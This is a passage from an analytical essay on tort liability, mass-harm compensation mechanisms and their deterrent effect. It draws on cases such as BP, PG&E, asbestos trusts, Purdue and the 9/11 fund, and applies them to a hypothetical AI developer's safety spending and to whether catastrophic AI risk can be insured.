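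During the negotiations, the claims administrator asked BP about a hypothetical firm of three accountants whose profits fell after the spill, partly because one of them was on medical leave. BP replied that the firm should be paid. BP later argued that claimants had to prove causation, but the court held it to the agreement. Judge Southwick reasoned that investigating why thousands of businesses had a bad year could be overwhelming.

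The full Fifth Circuit voted eight to five against rehearing the case. Judge Clement, dissenting, complained that the settlement could pay a phone shop that had burned down and a caravan park owner who had lost the park to foreclosure before the spill. BP lost its last appeal in December 2014, according to Fortune's *BP's settlement saga by the numbers* (2014).

These payments support the fear that mass claims become uncontrollable, but they came from a contract BP had signed, not from the duty itself. Claimants outside the settlement had a harder time. When a business called Classy Cycles sued under the Act, BP could argue that the business's records showed no lost profits, according to an order from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana.

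Checking causation would also have been expensive. The settlement programme paid more than 178,000 claims, at an average of about $67,000 each. If investigating each claim had cost $30,000, the handling cost assumed in the safeguard example, the checks would have cost $5.3 billion in total. They would have saved money only if more than 44% of the payments were undeserved. A looser test costs less to run but attracts false claims, and a company that expects to pay for losses it didn't cause may abandon worthwhile projects.

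### PG&E's bankruptcy

PG&E, which supplies most of northern California with electricity and gas, could not absorb its losses as BP did. California courts hold utilities liable for property damage from fires their equipment starts, even if the utilities were careful. One justification is that a utility can spread the cost among its customers by raising rates. Judge Meyer relied on the same reasoning when he argued that Con Edison could afford to compensate Julius Strauss. But in 2017 California regulators refused to let San Diego's utility charge customers $379 million for fires ten years earlier, so its shareholders had to pay.

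In November 2018, a worn hook nearly a century old broke on a PG&E transmission line and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing potential claims of more than $30 billion from that fire and others in 2017. It continued to supply power during the bankruptcy, apart from deliberate shutoffs in dangerous weather. It left bankruptcy in July 2020 after settling the fire claims for $25.5 billion.

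Insurers and investors who had bought insurers' claims received $11 billion of this in cash. Nearly 70,000 other victims had to rely on a trust with a nominal value of $13.5 billion, half in cash and half in PG&E shares. The trust owned about 22% of the company, but its shares were worth well under the promised $6.75 billion when the bankruptcy ended. The trust sold them gradually as the price recovered, and by 2024 it was paying about 70% of each approved claim. Paying in shares let PG&E keep cash for its operations, but another disastrous fire could have wiped out much of the earlier victims' compensation.

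So the utility survived, but its shareholders and many of its victims lost out. The state also helped PG&E by creating a wildfire fund of about $21 billion in July 2019, half paid by customers through their bills and half by the utilities' shareholders. Without the fund, investors might have demanded much higher returns before putting new money into PG&E.

The fund covers a utility's claims above $1 billion in a year. If regulators later decide that the utility acted unreasonably, it has to repay the fund, but usually only up to 20% of its shareholders' investment in power lines and related equipment. This limit applies only if the utility has a valid safety certificate and didn't consciously disregard safety. For Southern California Edison, the limit was roughly $4 billion in 2025. With a limit of $4 billion, the $30 million safeguard would save a developer at most $20 million a year in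 expected liability, so the developer wouldn't buy it.

In January 2025 the Eaton Fire killed 19 people near Los Angeles, and investigators looked at Edison's equipment as a possible cause. The fund's administrator warned that claims from this fire alone might use up all its money. A single fire could therefore threaten a fund designed to last for years, which supports the worry about correlated losses. In September California agreed to add up to $18 billion more, again from customers and shareholders, rather than bar the victims' claims.

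PG&E also shows that liability doesn't always produce care. The company faced strict liability for property damage and still left the hook in place. In October 2019, while bankrupt, it cut off more than 900,000 customer accounts in one windy period to avoid starting fires. This was certainly more cautious, but perhaps too cautious. PG&E didn't have to compensate customers for the blackouts, and California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that a customer could not sue over them because his claim would interfere with the regulator. A company that pays for fires but not for blackouts has a reason to choose blackouts even when they do more harm.

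### Texas drillers who had to post bonds

A change in the law that affects many firms is better evidence of how liability affects care than single disasters are. The economist Judson Boomhower studied what happened after Texas, in 2001, required every oil and gas operator to post a bond or other financial security, so that the state could recover some money if the operator went bankrupt. Two-fifths of Texas operators had revenue below about $86,000 a year. Before the requirement, many small operators could leave a damaged or unplugged well to the state and lose very little, which is an example of the judgment-proof problem.

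Firms had to comply when they renewed their annual licences, from March 2002 onwards. The state had assigned the renewal months, so Boomhower could compare the output of firms that already had bonds with that of similar firms that didn't yet need them. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* reports that about 16% of firms left the industry in the year the rule took effect, compared with about 10% in a normal year. The exit rate rose from 16.5% to 28.3% among the smallest fifth of firms but barely changed among the largest fifth. The smallest 80% of firms also cut production by about 5%.

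Safety improved considerably. The number of unplugged wells that firms left to the state when they went out of business fell from about 16 a month to about three. Violations of water protection rules fell by about a third among smaller firms, while the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports no meaningful change among large ones. Liability improved safety partly because the worst operators left and sold their wells to firms with better records, and partly because some of the other firms became more careful.

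Blowouts, the closest thing in the study to a catastrophe, fell by 69% relative to the number of drilling rigs. But Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms, so he compared the whole state before and after the law passed. Using Louisiana as a comparison, he estimates a fall of 51%, with a wide margin of error running from about 5% to almost 100%.

These results carry over best to companies with little to lose. Large drillers could already pay for the damage they might cause, so they didn't need a bond to make them care about it. A no-duty rule would put a rich company in roughly the small drillers' old position, though a company with good safety staff and procedures might not abandon them. Insurers could also judge a driller by its past violations, which are common enough to reveal something about its care, but a developer may have no comparable record before its first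 disaster.

The bonds have not solved the problem of abandoned wells. Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) reports a record backlog of more than 11,000 wells, and *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (Cowan, 2026) puts the cost of dealing with them at $202 million. The bonds may be too small. Under the 2001 law, an operator with 100 or more wells could post $250,000 for all of them. Plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000 a well, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, so 100 wells could cost $2 million to $18 million.

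Firms can also sell their worst wells before they have to pay to plug them. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, find that low-revenue wells are especially likely to go to low-revenue firms. Wells that change hands produce about as much as similar wells that don't, but are less likely to be plugged.

### Parent companies and toxic waste

A 1998 Supreme Court ruling, by contrast, reduced liability for some parent companies. Under the federal Superfund law, the government can make a company clean up its toxic waste, but the company may be a subsidiary that can't afford to. Courts in some parts of the country had been willing to make the parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely could have. Courts elsewhere required something closer to fraud or abuse of the corporate form. In *Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and ruled that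 a parent was directly liable only if it had operated the polluting plant itself.

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the ruling as a natural experiment. With data from 1994 to 2003, they compared plants in places where parents gained protection with plants in places where the narrower rule already applied. Many of the 6,953 parent companies in the sample owned several plants, so Akey and Appel could compare plants with the same parent. They also allowed for national trends in each chemical.

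In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic waste onto or into the ground than the comparison plants. They also became 15% to 17% less likely to change their equipment or production processes to reduce pollution. Such changes were already rare, occurring in about 5% of yearly reports on a plant's use of a chemical. The increase in pollution was concentrated among financially weaker subsidiaries, as one would expect if their parents had been worried about having to pay liabilities the subsidiaries couldn't.

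The parents saved money by taking less care, but output and employment did not change detectably. This matters for Hylton's argument that a no-duty rule can subsidise useful activity. Akey and Appel suggest that the costs of cleanup and pollution control are often fixed, so saving them doesn't make an extra unit cheaper to produce. The same is true of the $30 million safeguard if its cost is fixed.

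This is probably the closest study to a no-duty ruling, since a court reduced the liability of a whole class of defendants. The effect is fairly small, but so was the legal change, because the subsidiary still had to pay what it could and environmental regulators could still act against operating plants. A rule that removed all liability to strangers might have a larger effect. On the other hand, these plants released waste every year, and managers may think differently about a disaster they never expect to see.

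Companies may pollute even when they are fully liable. DuPont, the polymer supplier in the implant cases, caused pollution that eventually cost it about a billion dollars. Shapira and Zingales, in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used DuPont's internal documents to argue that polluting was nevertheless rational for the company, given the chance that nobody would detect it. Preventing the pollution would have cost less than the damage to people's health.

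The same calculation applies to the safeguard. Without it, the developer can expect to pay $100 million a year in damages if victims can always prove who harmed them. If they can prove it only a quarter of the time, expected damages fall to $25 million, and the developer doesn't spend the $30 million that the safeguard costs. A duty may therefore achieve little unless someone can trace the harm, which is easy after a blackout but could be difficult after an attack by an escaped computer worm.

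### Hospitals, accidents and limits on damages

Medical malpractice has produced the largest body of evidence on deterrence, and the findings are mixed. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) examines five states that, between 2003 and 2005, capped damages for pain and suffering and similar losses. It compares rates of preventable harm in those states' hospitals with rates in states that did not adopt caps. The abstract, which Public Citizen reprints, reports "consistent evidence that patient safety generally falls" after the reforms.

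By contrast, Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, associated tort reforms in general with 24,000 fewer deaths overall. They compared states' rates of accidental death, excluding traffic accidents, from 1981 to 2000. The reduction averages 1,200 deaths a year, in a period when roughly 45,000 Americans died each year in such accidents. They argue that lower liability costs make medicines, safety equipment and medical services cheaper, so people buy more of them. People may also be more careful if they expect less compensation.

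Both studies could be right. A cap might make hospitals slightly less careful while attracting more doctors to the state, so that people with serious injuries get treatment sooner. But Rubin and Shepherd found that caps on pain-and-suffering damages were associated with fewer deaths, and reforms of the collateral source rule with more. That rule stops a court from deducting a victim's insurance payments from the damages, so reforming it usually lowers what defendants pay, as a cap does. Lower liability alone can't easily explain why one reform would reduce deaths and the other increase them. States also chose when to adopt these reforms, perhaps in response to problems that also affected deaths.

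Frakes and Jena found surprisingly little direct evidence on whether malpractice law makes doctors more careful. On Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new research, a reviewer of Zabinski and Black's work called the wider evidence on whether tort law deters "maddeningly inconclusive" after four decades.

None of this applies easily to strangers hurt in a catastrophe. A cap removes only part of the damages, and doctors have insurance, so it may affect them only weakly. Doctors also meet their patients and usually want to help them. Rubin and Shepherd's argument about prices is relevant to a technology that prevents accidents, but a lower price benefits strangers only if the product also makes them safer.

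### Why rare disasters leave so little evidence

No study isolates how a no-duty rule for mass harm affects care. The Texas law made it harder to escape liability through bankruptcy, *Bestfoods* protected parent companies, and the malpractice reforms reduced what victims could collect. In each case, someone still owed a duty to most of the people at risk.

A direct test might compare blackouts in New York with blackouts in states where injured strangers can sue the utility. But large blackouts are rare and also depend on the weather, the age of the network and what neighbouring utilities do, so it would be very hard to isolate the effect of the Strauss ruling.

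In the safeguard example, ten developers without the safeguard would have a 37% chance of getting through 20 years without a disaster, and ten developers with it would have a 67% chance. Two decades without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the developers had been careful. Researchers would need about 6,100 years of experience from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. With ten developers in each group, that would take 610 years.

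Researchers therefore have to study smaller and more frequent failures. In Texas, rule violations and blowouts both fell, which is some reason to think ordinary carelessness and serious accidents are related. But they may not be related where preventing them takes different precautions, like the testing and containment in the safeguard example.

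## Class actions, compensation funds and bankruptcy trusts as alternatives

Courts and legislatures have handled many mass harms without denying a duty of care. They have combined thousands of claims into one proceeding, put a bankrupt company's assets into a trust for the people it injured, and set up funds that pay victims without requiring proof that anyone was careless. These methods can cut legal costs and keep useful firms in business, but some give firms little more reason to take care than a no-duty rule would.

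### Hearing many claims together

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim, and the result binds them all. When the class seeks money, its members can usually opt out and sue on their own. In multidistrict litigation, each claimant has a separate lawsuit, but a panel of federal judges sends similar lawsuits from around the country to one judge, who supervises the exchange of evidence and decides which experts are reliable enough to testify. The judge may also try a few of the lawsuits as test cases so that both sides can estimate what the rest are worth.

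Resolving claims together instead of trying each one can save courts an enormous amount of time. Johnson & Johnson (2026) reports roughly 76,000 claims that its talcum powder caused ovarian cancer. If each trial took two weeks, a single judge would need about 3,000 years to hear them all.

In the safeguard example, 100 million people each lost $200 and each claim cost $300 to handle, which made the duty too expensive to enforce. Suppose they brought one class action instead. Lawyers, experts and the court would cost $500 million, and sending out the money would cost another $5 a person, for a total of $1 billion, or $10 a person. With a 0.2% chance each year of needing the class action, its expected cost is $2 million a year, and the duty goes from a net loss of $30 million a year to a net gain of $28 million. Many people never collect such small payments, but this doesn't weaken deterrence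 as long as the unclaimed money doesn't go back to the developer.

Rosenberg (2002), in *Mandatory-Litigation Class Action*, goes further and argues that class actions that claimants cannot leave are the best way to deter accidents and to insure people against them. This is partly because, in separate lawsuits, a defendant has more reason to invest in evidence than any one claimant does. Suppose a $2 million study of a developer's testing would help to settle whether the developer was careless. A developer facing 200,000 claims of $100,000 each would pay for its own study, because the result affects every case. No claimant would spend $2 million to win $100,000, but in a class action the study would cost each of them $10. Law firms with thousands of clients get some of the same benefit without a class action.

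Collective treatment can also make a company pay for harm that nobody can trace to particular victims. Suppose a chemical raises the number of cancers in a town from 100 to 130. Each patient has a 23% chance of being one of the extra 30. Courts usually require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, so all 130 claims would fail. If the chemical had raised the number to 250, each patient would have a 60% chance, and the company would pay for all 250 cancers although it caused only 150. Rosenberg has argued since the 1980s for proportional damages, under which the company would pay each patient 23% of their loss in the first case and 60% in the second. In both cases, its total payments would be about equal to the harm it caused.

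*Class Actions in Mississippi* (2005) proposes doing this in two stages. A court would first make the defendant pay for the total harm, the amount that matters for deterrence, and then divide the money according to how badly each person was hurt. In *Individual Justice and Collectivizing Risk-Based Claims in Mass-Exposure Cases*, Rosenberg argues that people would choose compulsory collective treatment if they could decide in advance. That seems plausible for people who don't know whether they will be among the victims, but someone who already has a broken hip and a strong case may prefer to sue individually.

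### What the Supreme Court allows

American courts can't go nearly as far as Rosenberg would like. In *Amchem* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected a class settlement of asbestos claims against 20 companies. People who were already ill wanted generous payments at once, while people who had been exposed but were still healthy needed the money to last for decades. The same representatives couldn't bargain for both groups, and their members' exposures and illnesses differed too much for a single class.

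In *Ortiz* (1999), the Court rejected a compulsory $1.535 billion settlement with Fibreboard, another asbestos company. Judges had long allowed compulsory classes, whose members can't opt out, when a limited fund was too small to pay everyone. But the lawyers had mostly agreed on the size of this fund, and Fibreboard would have kept almost all of its net worth. The Court wanted independent evidence of the limit, much as Judge Meyer had wanted evidence from Con Edison. Campos (2012) describes further doubts on the Court about whether compulsory classes for money claims are constitutional.

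These rulings didn't stop companies from offering standard terms to thousands of claimants and letting each one decide. Such offers often depend on nearly everyone accepting. Merck's $4.85 billion settlement over the painkiller Vioxx in 2007 required participating lawyers to recommend it to all their eligible clients and, where ethical rules allowed, to stop representing any who refused. Clients who would lose their lawyer by refusing may have little real choice.

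### Weak claims and pressure to settle

The most serious objection to hearing claims together is that it can make a company pay for harm it didn't cause. In the federal talc litigation, the claimants withdrew the experts who were supposed to link talc to the cancers in two test cases. On 22 July 2026 the court ordered the claimants to show why it shouldn't dismiss the remaining claims. Five days later, Johnson & Johnson announced a $5.5 billion settlement, conditional on at least 95% of claimants joining. It works out to about $72,000 a claim before lawyers' fees.

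Johnson & Johnson regards the order as proof that the claims were baseless. According to The Jersey Vindicator, the claimants' lawyers replied that talc only had to be a major contributing factor, and that testimony about six women shouldn't decide tens of thousands of other cases. If the company is right, the $5.5 billion does not improve safety. If talc slightly raises the risk of cancer, this is the kind of case Rosenberg has in mind, where every individual claim might fail even though the product caused some of the cancers.

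A company may pay billions to settle claims it expects to win because losing would be very expensive. Suppose a class sues the developer for $20 billion and has a 10% chance of winning. The expected cost is $2 billion, but the developer might pay $3 billion to avoid the gamble. If 200,000 claimants sued separately, each with an independent 10% chance of winning $100,000, the developer would almost always pay close to $2 billion in total.

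However, separate trials also produce extreme results. Bloomberg Law's *J&J Talc Jury Awards $1.56 Billion to Asbestos Cancer Victim* (2025) reports a single verdict of $1.56 billion. The case involved a different cancer, and a judge could still reduce the award, but four payments of that size would exceed the $5.5 billion settlement. The prospect of a settlement can also attract claims. Bloomberg Law's *J&J Talc Cancer Suits Rise 17% After Failed Settlement Push* (2025) puts the number of talc lawsuits at about 73,570 in September 2025, up from 62,830 nine months earlier.

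Class actions can also make a company pay too little. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, warns that class lawyers may put their fees ahead of absent clients, and that judges have trouble scrutinising a settlement when neither side criticises it. So collective liability may be well above or below the harm a company caused. A judge can reduce both errors by testing the scientific evidence early and trying a representative sample of cases, whereas a no-duty rule eliminates strong claims along with weak ones.

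### Johns-Manville and the asbestos trusts

Johns-Manville, once the largest American maker of asbestos products, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. Asbestos diseases often take decades to appear, so many of its future victims didn't yet know they were ill. If the company had divided its assets among the people who had already sued, these later victims would have received nothing.

Its reorganisation plan put money, insurance payments and most of the company's shares into a trust. Lederer (2005) told a Senate committee that the trust, which began in 1988, took over existing and future injury claims. By the end of 2002, it had received claims from 558,104 people, more than three-quarters of those RAND counted as having filed an asbestos claim. The company survived and now belongs to Berkshire Hathaway.

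In 1994 Congress wrote this arrangement into section 524(g) of the Bankruptcy Code. A court can order everyone with an asbestos claim to seek payment from the trust instead of the reorganised company. At least 75% of the current claimants who vote must agree. The court must also appoint someone to represent future victims, and the trust must treat present and future claims in much the same way.

The Manville trust paid claims in full at first but soon ran short of money. From 1995 it paid only 10% of each claim's value, and in 2001 it cut this to 5%. The table shows what four trusts would pay for mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. The claim values and earlier payment percentages come from the Pennsylvania General Assembly (2013), and the 2025 percentages come from Drugwatch, a consumer website. The 2025 payments are based on the assumption that the trusts haven't changed those claim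 values.

| Trust | Value of claim | Share paid, 2013 | Payment, 2013 | Share paid, 2025 | Payment, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manville | $350,000 | 7.5% | $26,250 | 5.1% | $17,850 |
| USG | $155,000 | 20% | $31,000 | 11% | $17,050 |
| Armstrong | $110,000 | 20% | $22,000 | 10.8% | $11,880 |
| Kaiser | $70,000 | 35% | $24,500 | 10.6% | $7,420 |

Later victims are doing worse than earlier ones despite the promise of equal treatment, because each trust has to guess how many people will fall ill. But victims can claim from every trust whose company exposed them. Someone who qualified for all eight trusts on the Pennsylvania list would have received $154,680, or 13% of the combined value of the claims.

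Motley Rice, a law firm that represents asbestos victims, says the Manville trust has paid over $5 billion to more than a million people, or about $5,000 each on average. The GAO reported in 2011 that asbestos trusts together had paid about $17.5 billion on 3.3 million claims by the end of 2010.

A trust cannot prevent the harm it pays for, because that harm has already happened. Deterrence depends on how much a company's owners expect to lose at the time they cause the harm. Manville's trust received about 80% of the company's shares, so the old shareholders lost most of their investment, as they would have in an ordinary bankruptcy. PG&E's fire victims likewise became part-owners. A trust therefore preserves about as much deterrence as the company's assets allow, unless the owners can protect their own money in the bankruptcy.

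### Purdue and Johnson & Johnson

Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, filed for bankruptcy in 2019. Its owners, members of the Sackler family, did not file for bankruptcy themselves, but they offered to contribute up to about $6 billion to a settlement if the court barred everyone from suing them over opioids, including people who had rejected the deal.

The Supreme Court ruled five to four in June 2024 that bankruptcy law didn't allow a reorganization plan to release claims against parties that weren't bankrupt without the claimants' consent (SCOTUSblog's *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P*). The Congressional Research Service notes that the majority pointed to section 524(g), in which Congress had expressly allowed such releases for asbestos. The American Health Law Association's *U.S. Supreme Court Nixes Purdue Pharma's $6 Billion* reports that Justice Kavanaugh,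 dissenting, called the decision "devastating for more than 100,000 opioid victims".

Requiring claimants' consent to release the Sacklers delayed a Purdue settlement but didn't prevent one. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid* (2026) reports that a new settlement took effect on 1 May 2026, with more money from the Sacklers than before. Only people who accept payment give up their claims against the family. Bloomberg Law's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal* reports that over 99% of voting creditors supported the deal.

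The Purdue bankruptcy was still an expensive way to pay people. Mulvihill (2026) reports in *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* that legal and professional fees had passed $1 billion, while individual victims could expect about $8,000 to $16,000 each. Bloomberg Law puts the total for individuals and families at roughly $850 million, less than the fees, with most of the remaining money going to governments to fight addiction.

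The Sacklers received about $10.7 billion from Purdue between 2008 and 2018 and say that nearly half went to taxes. They will now pay about $6.5 billion over 15 years. If the payments after 2029 are equal, the total is worth about $5 billion today at a 5% interest rate. This is roughly what the Sacklers say they kept after tax, ignoring investment returns. If owners only have to return their profits when they are caught, they still have a financial reason to take the risk.

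Johnson & Johnson's case was different because the company could plainly afford to pay. It put its talc liabilities into a subsidiary and tried to settle them through its bankruptcy. After two attempts failed, Judge Christopher Lopez rejected a third, worth about $9 billion, in March 2025, finding that the plan had too little support and that the subsidiary did not belong in bankruptcy (Carrier Management, 2025). The American Bankruptcy Institute quotes his criticism of voting irregularities "all done to get to 75% at any cost". He also refused to make an exception to the Purdue ruling for a plan that promised to pay claims in full, according to Cadwalader's *Johnson & Johnson's Red River Bankruptcy Strategy Sinks on Third-Party Release Issues* (2025).

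These attempts delayed the federal lawsuits for more than three years, and some of the women died while they waited. The later offer of $5.5 billion was also much lower than the $9 billion plan Lopez had rejected (Chapman, 2026, *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc settlement*). A right to refuse a settlement helps victims with strong evidence more than those with weak evidence. Even so, there are good reasons to keep solvent companies out of bankruptcy. If a rich developer could move its liabilities into a subsidiary and limit what it paid, it would have less reason to buy the safeguard.

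### The September 11 fund

Congress created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund 11 days after the 2001 attacks. The same law limited the airlines' liability to their existing insurance, because Congress feared the industry would collapse. Families could still sue, but those who joined the fund received public money instead.

The fund's administrator, the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, later ran BP's first claims fund. Feinberg, Biros and colleagues (2004) report in *Final Report of the Special Master* that the earlier fund paid $7.049 billion in 33 months to the families of 2,880 people who died and to 2,680 people who were injured. The average award was over $2 million for a death and nearly $400,000 for an injury. Awards depended partly on lost income, and the fund deducted life insurance and similar payments. About 97% of the families of the dead joined. Claimants could have a hearing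 if they wanted one, and the fund held 3,962, so collective treatment doesn't have to deprive people of a chance to tell their story.

Running the fund cost $86.9 million, or 1.2% of what it paid out. That is about $11,700 for each of the 7,403 claims, compared with the $30,000 assumed in the safeguard example. But Feinberg and his firm worked for nothing, and more than a thousand lawyers represented families for free. The fund also avoided the most expensive questions in a lawsuit, since Congress barred it from considering fault and nobody disputed what had brought down the towers.

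The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund did not avoid the problem of open-ended claims. Many people who had breathed in dust near the towers became ill later, and Congress reopened the fund in 2011. The fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) puts the awards since then at over $16.8 billion, to more than 71,000 people. Congress has set no overall limit and has promised to fund awards until 2092 (Congressional Research Service's *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF)*). Taxpayers can bear this cost more easily than an airline can, but they don't control airport security staff.

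In the earlier example, a developer that expected a similar rescue would have no financial reason to spend $30 million a year on the safeguard, because its victims would receive the same payments whether or not it did. The airlines couldn't have counted on such a fund before 2001. Firms in other industries now have a precedent, although Feinberg defended the fund only as a unique national response and didn't think the attacks' victims were more deserving than other victims of terrorism.

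### The vaccine programme

The vaccine programme began after firms left the market, much as DuPont later left the market for implant materials. In the early 1980s, parents sued over injuries they blamed on the DTP vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that two of the three American manufacturers withdrew and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. Vaccines slow the spread of disease and so also protect people who haven't had them, which made the external benefits that Hylton emphasises large.

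Congress responded in 1986 with a no-fault programme, meant to compensate the injured while keeping vaccines available and their costs stable (HRSA (2025)). Manufacturers pay a tax of 75 cents on each dose for every disease it prevents. People who believe a vaccine injured them must apply to the programme before they can sue the manufacturer. If an injury is on an official list and meets its conditions, claimants don't have to prove that the vaccine caused it, though the government can try to show that something else did.

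Between October 1988 and August 2026, the programme decided 26,670 claims and compensated half of them, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). It paid $5.02 billion to claimants and about $650 million to lawyers, including those who lost. Lawyers' fees and costs therefore came to 13 cents per dollar of compensation, far below the $1.38 in expenses that RAND's asbestos figures imply. However, the 13 cents excludes the cost of court and government staff. Cases usually take two to three years.

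The tax raises money from the right industry, but it gives a manufacturer no reward for making a safer vaccine. A company that halved its vaccine's side effects would pay the same 75 cents. The Supreme Court also ruled in *Bruesewitz* that victims can't sue a manufacturer for failing to use a safer design, though they can still sue on other grounds, such as a contaminated batch. The loss of deterrence may be modest because regulators test and license every vaccine, and doctors can stop using a bad one. An industry without such supervision would be a poor candidate for the same exemption.

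### Making a fund reward care

A fund can deter carelessness if firms that take more care pay less. It can charge each firm according to its risk. It can also pay victims quickly and then recover the money from the responsible firm if it was careless, as German employers do after paying an injured worker's wages.

The table compares ways to finance a fund for the $20 billion harm. Each figure is the developer's expected yearly cost, including the $30 million safeguard if the developer buys it. The last two rows assume that the developer pays only if it was careless and that courts judge carelessness correctly.

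| Source of money | Cost without the safeguard | Cost with the safeguard | Safeguard bought? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | Nothing | $30 million | No |
| Flat levy of $40 million | $40 million | $70 million | No |
| Levy equal to expected harm | $100 million | $70 million | Yes |
| Levy that reflects 40% of the safeguard's effect | $100 million | $106 million | No |
| Full recovery from a careless developer | $100 million | $30 million | Yes |
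| Recovery limited to $4 billion | $20 million | $30 million | No |

A levy can be imperfect, but it must fall by more than $30 million when the developer installs the safeguard, so it must reflect more than half of the reduction in risk. Officials would face the same forecasting problem as with Viscusi and Zeckhauser's tax. Recovering money from the developer after the event largely avoids that problem, but works only if the developer owed a duty and has money left. A legislature could combine the two by charging a small risk-based levy and letting the fund recover the rest.

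In the American nuclear industry, the firms that create the risk of an accident share its cost equally. Under a 1957 law, each nuclear site carries $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool pay up to about $158 million per reactor, which provides up to about $15 billion more in total (NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*). If that runs out, they can be charged up to 5% more. The law leaves any remaining losses to Congress.

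The pool has worked well on a small scale. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. But the whole pool would cover less than the $20 billion harm, and careless and careful owners would pay the same amount per reactor towards the second layer. If 20 AI developers shared the $20 billion equally, one that installed the safeguard would save itself $3 million a year and the other 19 a combined $57 million. It would install the safeguard only if the others paid or pressured it to, as under Friedman's proposal for shared liability. Nuclear operators created such a system after Three Mile Island by setting up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

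### How the alternatives compare

| Method | Legal and running costs | What victims receive | Incentive to take care | If the firm can't pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | Lowest | Their own insurance or public benefits | None from liability | The firm is safe and the victims bear the loss |
| Individual suits | Highest | Full damages for some, often after years, and nothing for small losses | Strong if victims can prove their cases | Early claimants may take most of the money |
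| Class action or multidistrict litigation | Much lower per claim | Closer to an average payment | Strong, but settlements can be too high or too low | A compulsory class can share a limited fund if the limit is real |
| Bankruptcy trust | Low per claim, after an expensive bankruptcy | Often a small share of the claim | Limited to what the owners lose | The business can continue with new owners |
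| Fund paid by taxpayers or a flat levy | Low | Faster and often generous payments | None from the fund | The firm is safe and others pay |
| Fund that recovers from careless firms | Low, plus one lawsuit | The same as from other funds | Strong up to the limit on recovery | The fund covers the shortfall |

The last method would have suited the 1977 blackout. Con Edison could no longer dispute its gross negligence, so the main task left was to find out who had been hurt and how badly. Handling claims from ten times as many injured civilians as Corwin and Miles counted would have cost about $24 million at the September 11 fund's cost per claim. A blackout fund could then have recovered the estimated $160 million in damages from the company.

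Judge Kaye had no power to create such a fund, but her court's decision affected who had a reason to ask the legislature for one. Airlines, vaccine manufacturers and Californian utilities all faced liability, warned that it might ruin them, and got help from lawmakers, in the airlines' case within 11 days. People who fall on dark stairs in different parts of a city are much less organised. Recognising a duty gives a company that finds it unbearable a reason to lobby for a fund or a cap, whereas denying the duty removes that reason and leaves the lobbying to victims, who probably can't do it effectively.

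A powerful industry may obtain a cap on its liability without a compensation fund, or lawmakers may act too late to save a useful service. Even so, legislators can require insurance, inspections or risk-based payments in return for limiting liability, while a judge who denies a duty of care secures none of these for the public.

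## Whether catastrophic AI risk can be insured

A law that makes frontier AI developers carry insurance works only if insurers will sell it to them. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate". If so, defenders of no-duty rules have a better example of an uninsurable risk than Con Edison.

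### The cover developers have now

OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Insurance Journal (2025). One of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was much lower, and all of them agreed that the cover was far too small for the lawsuits OpenAI faced. Even $300 million would cover only 1.5% of the $20 billion harm in the safeguard example. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Both companies have explored using investors' money to settle claims.

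Other industries can buy much more cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that airlines and nuclear operators have policies worth billions of dollars, and that a company with several might have as much as $20 billion of cover. Its author, Cristian Trout, treats that as the limit of what private insurers can provide. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and could gain from a law requiring developers to buy cover, though it did not fund the research.

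American property and liability insurers have about $1.1 trillion of surplus capital, far more than $20 billion. But Trout roughly estimates that this capital supports $30 trillion to $45 trillion of cover for everything else they insure.

Businesses that use AI are also losing cover. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts more than 60 insurance groups that have asked state regulators to let them exclude AI from their policies. Regulators had approved over 80% of these requests by April. Most insurers used standard wording that became available in January 2026, but W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a customer could lose cover because a claimant's lawyer mentioned AI in the complaint. Some insurers may never use the exclusions,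 and AIG said it had no current plans to. But *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies by November.

Older insurance policies often don't mention AI. Trout reports that brokers expect these policies to cover most of the small AI losses seen so far, partly because courts usually read ambiguous wording in the customer's favour. But policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit what the insurer pays for any one error. Most of the economy therefore has no insurance against an AI catastrophe.

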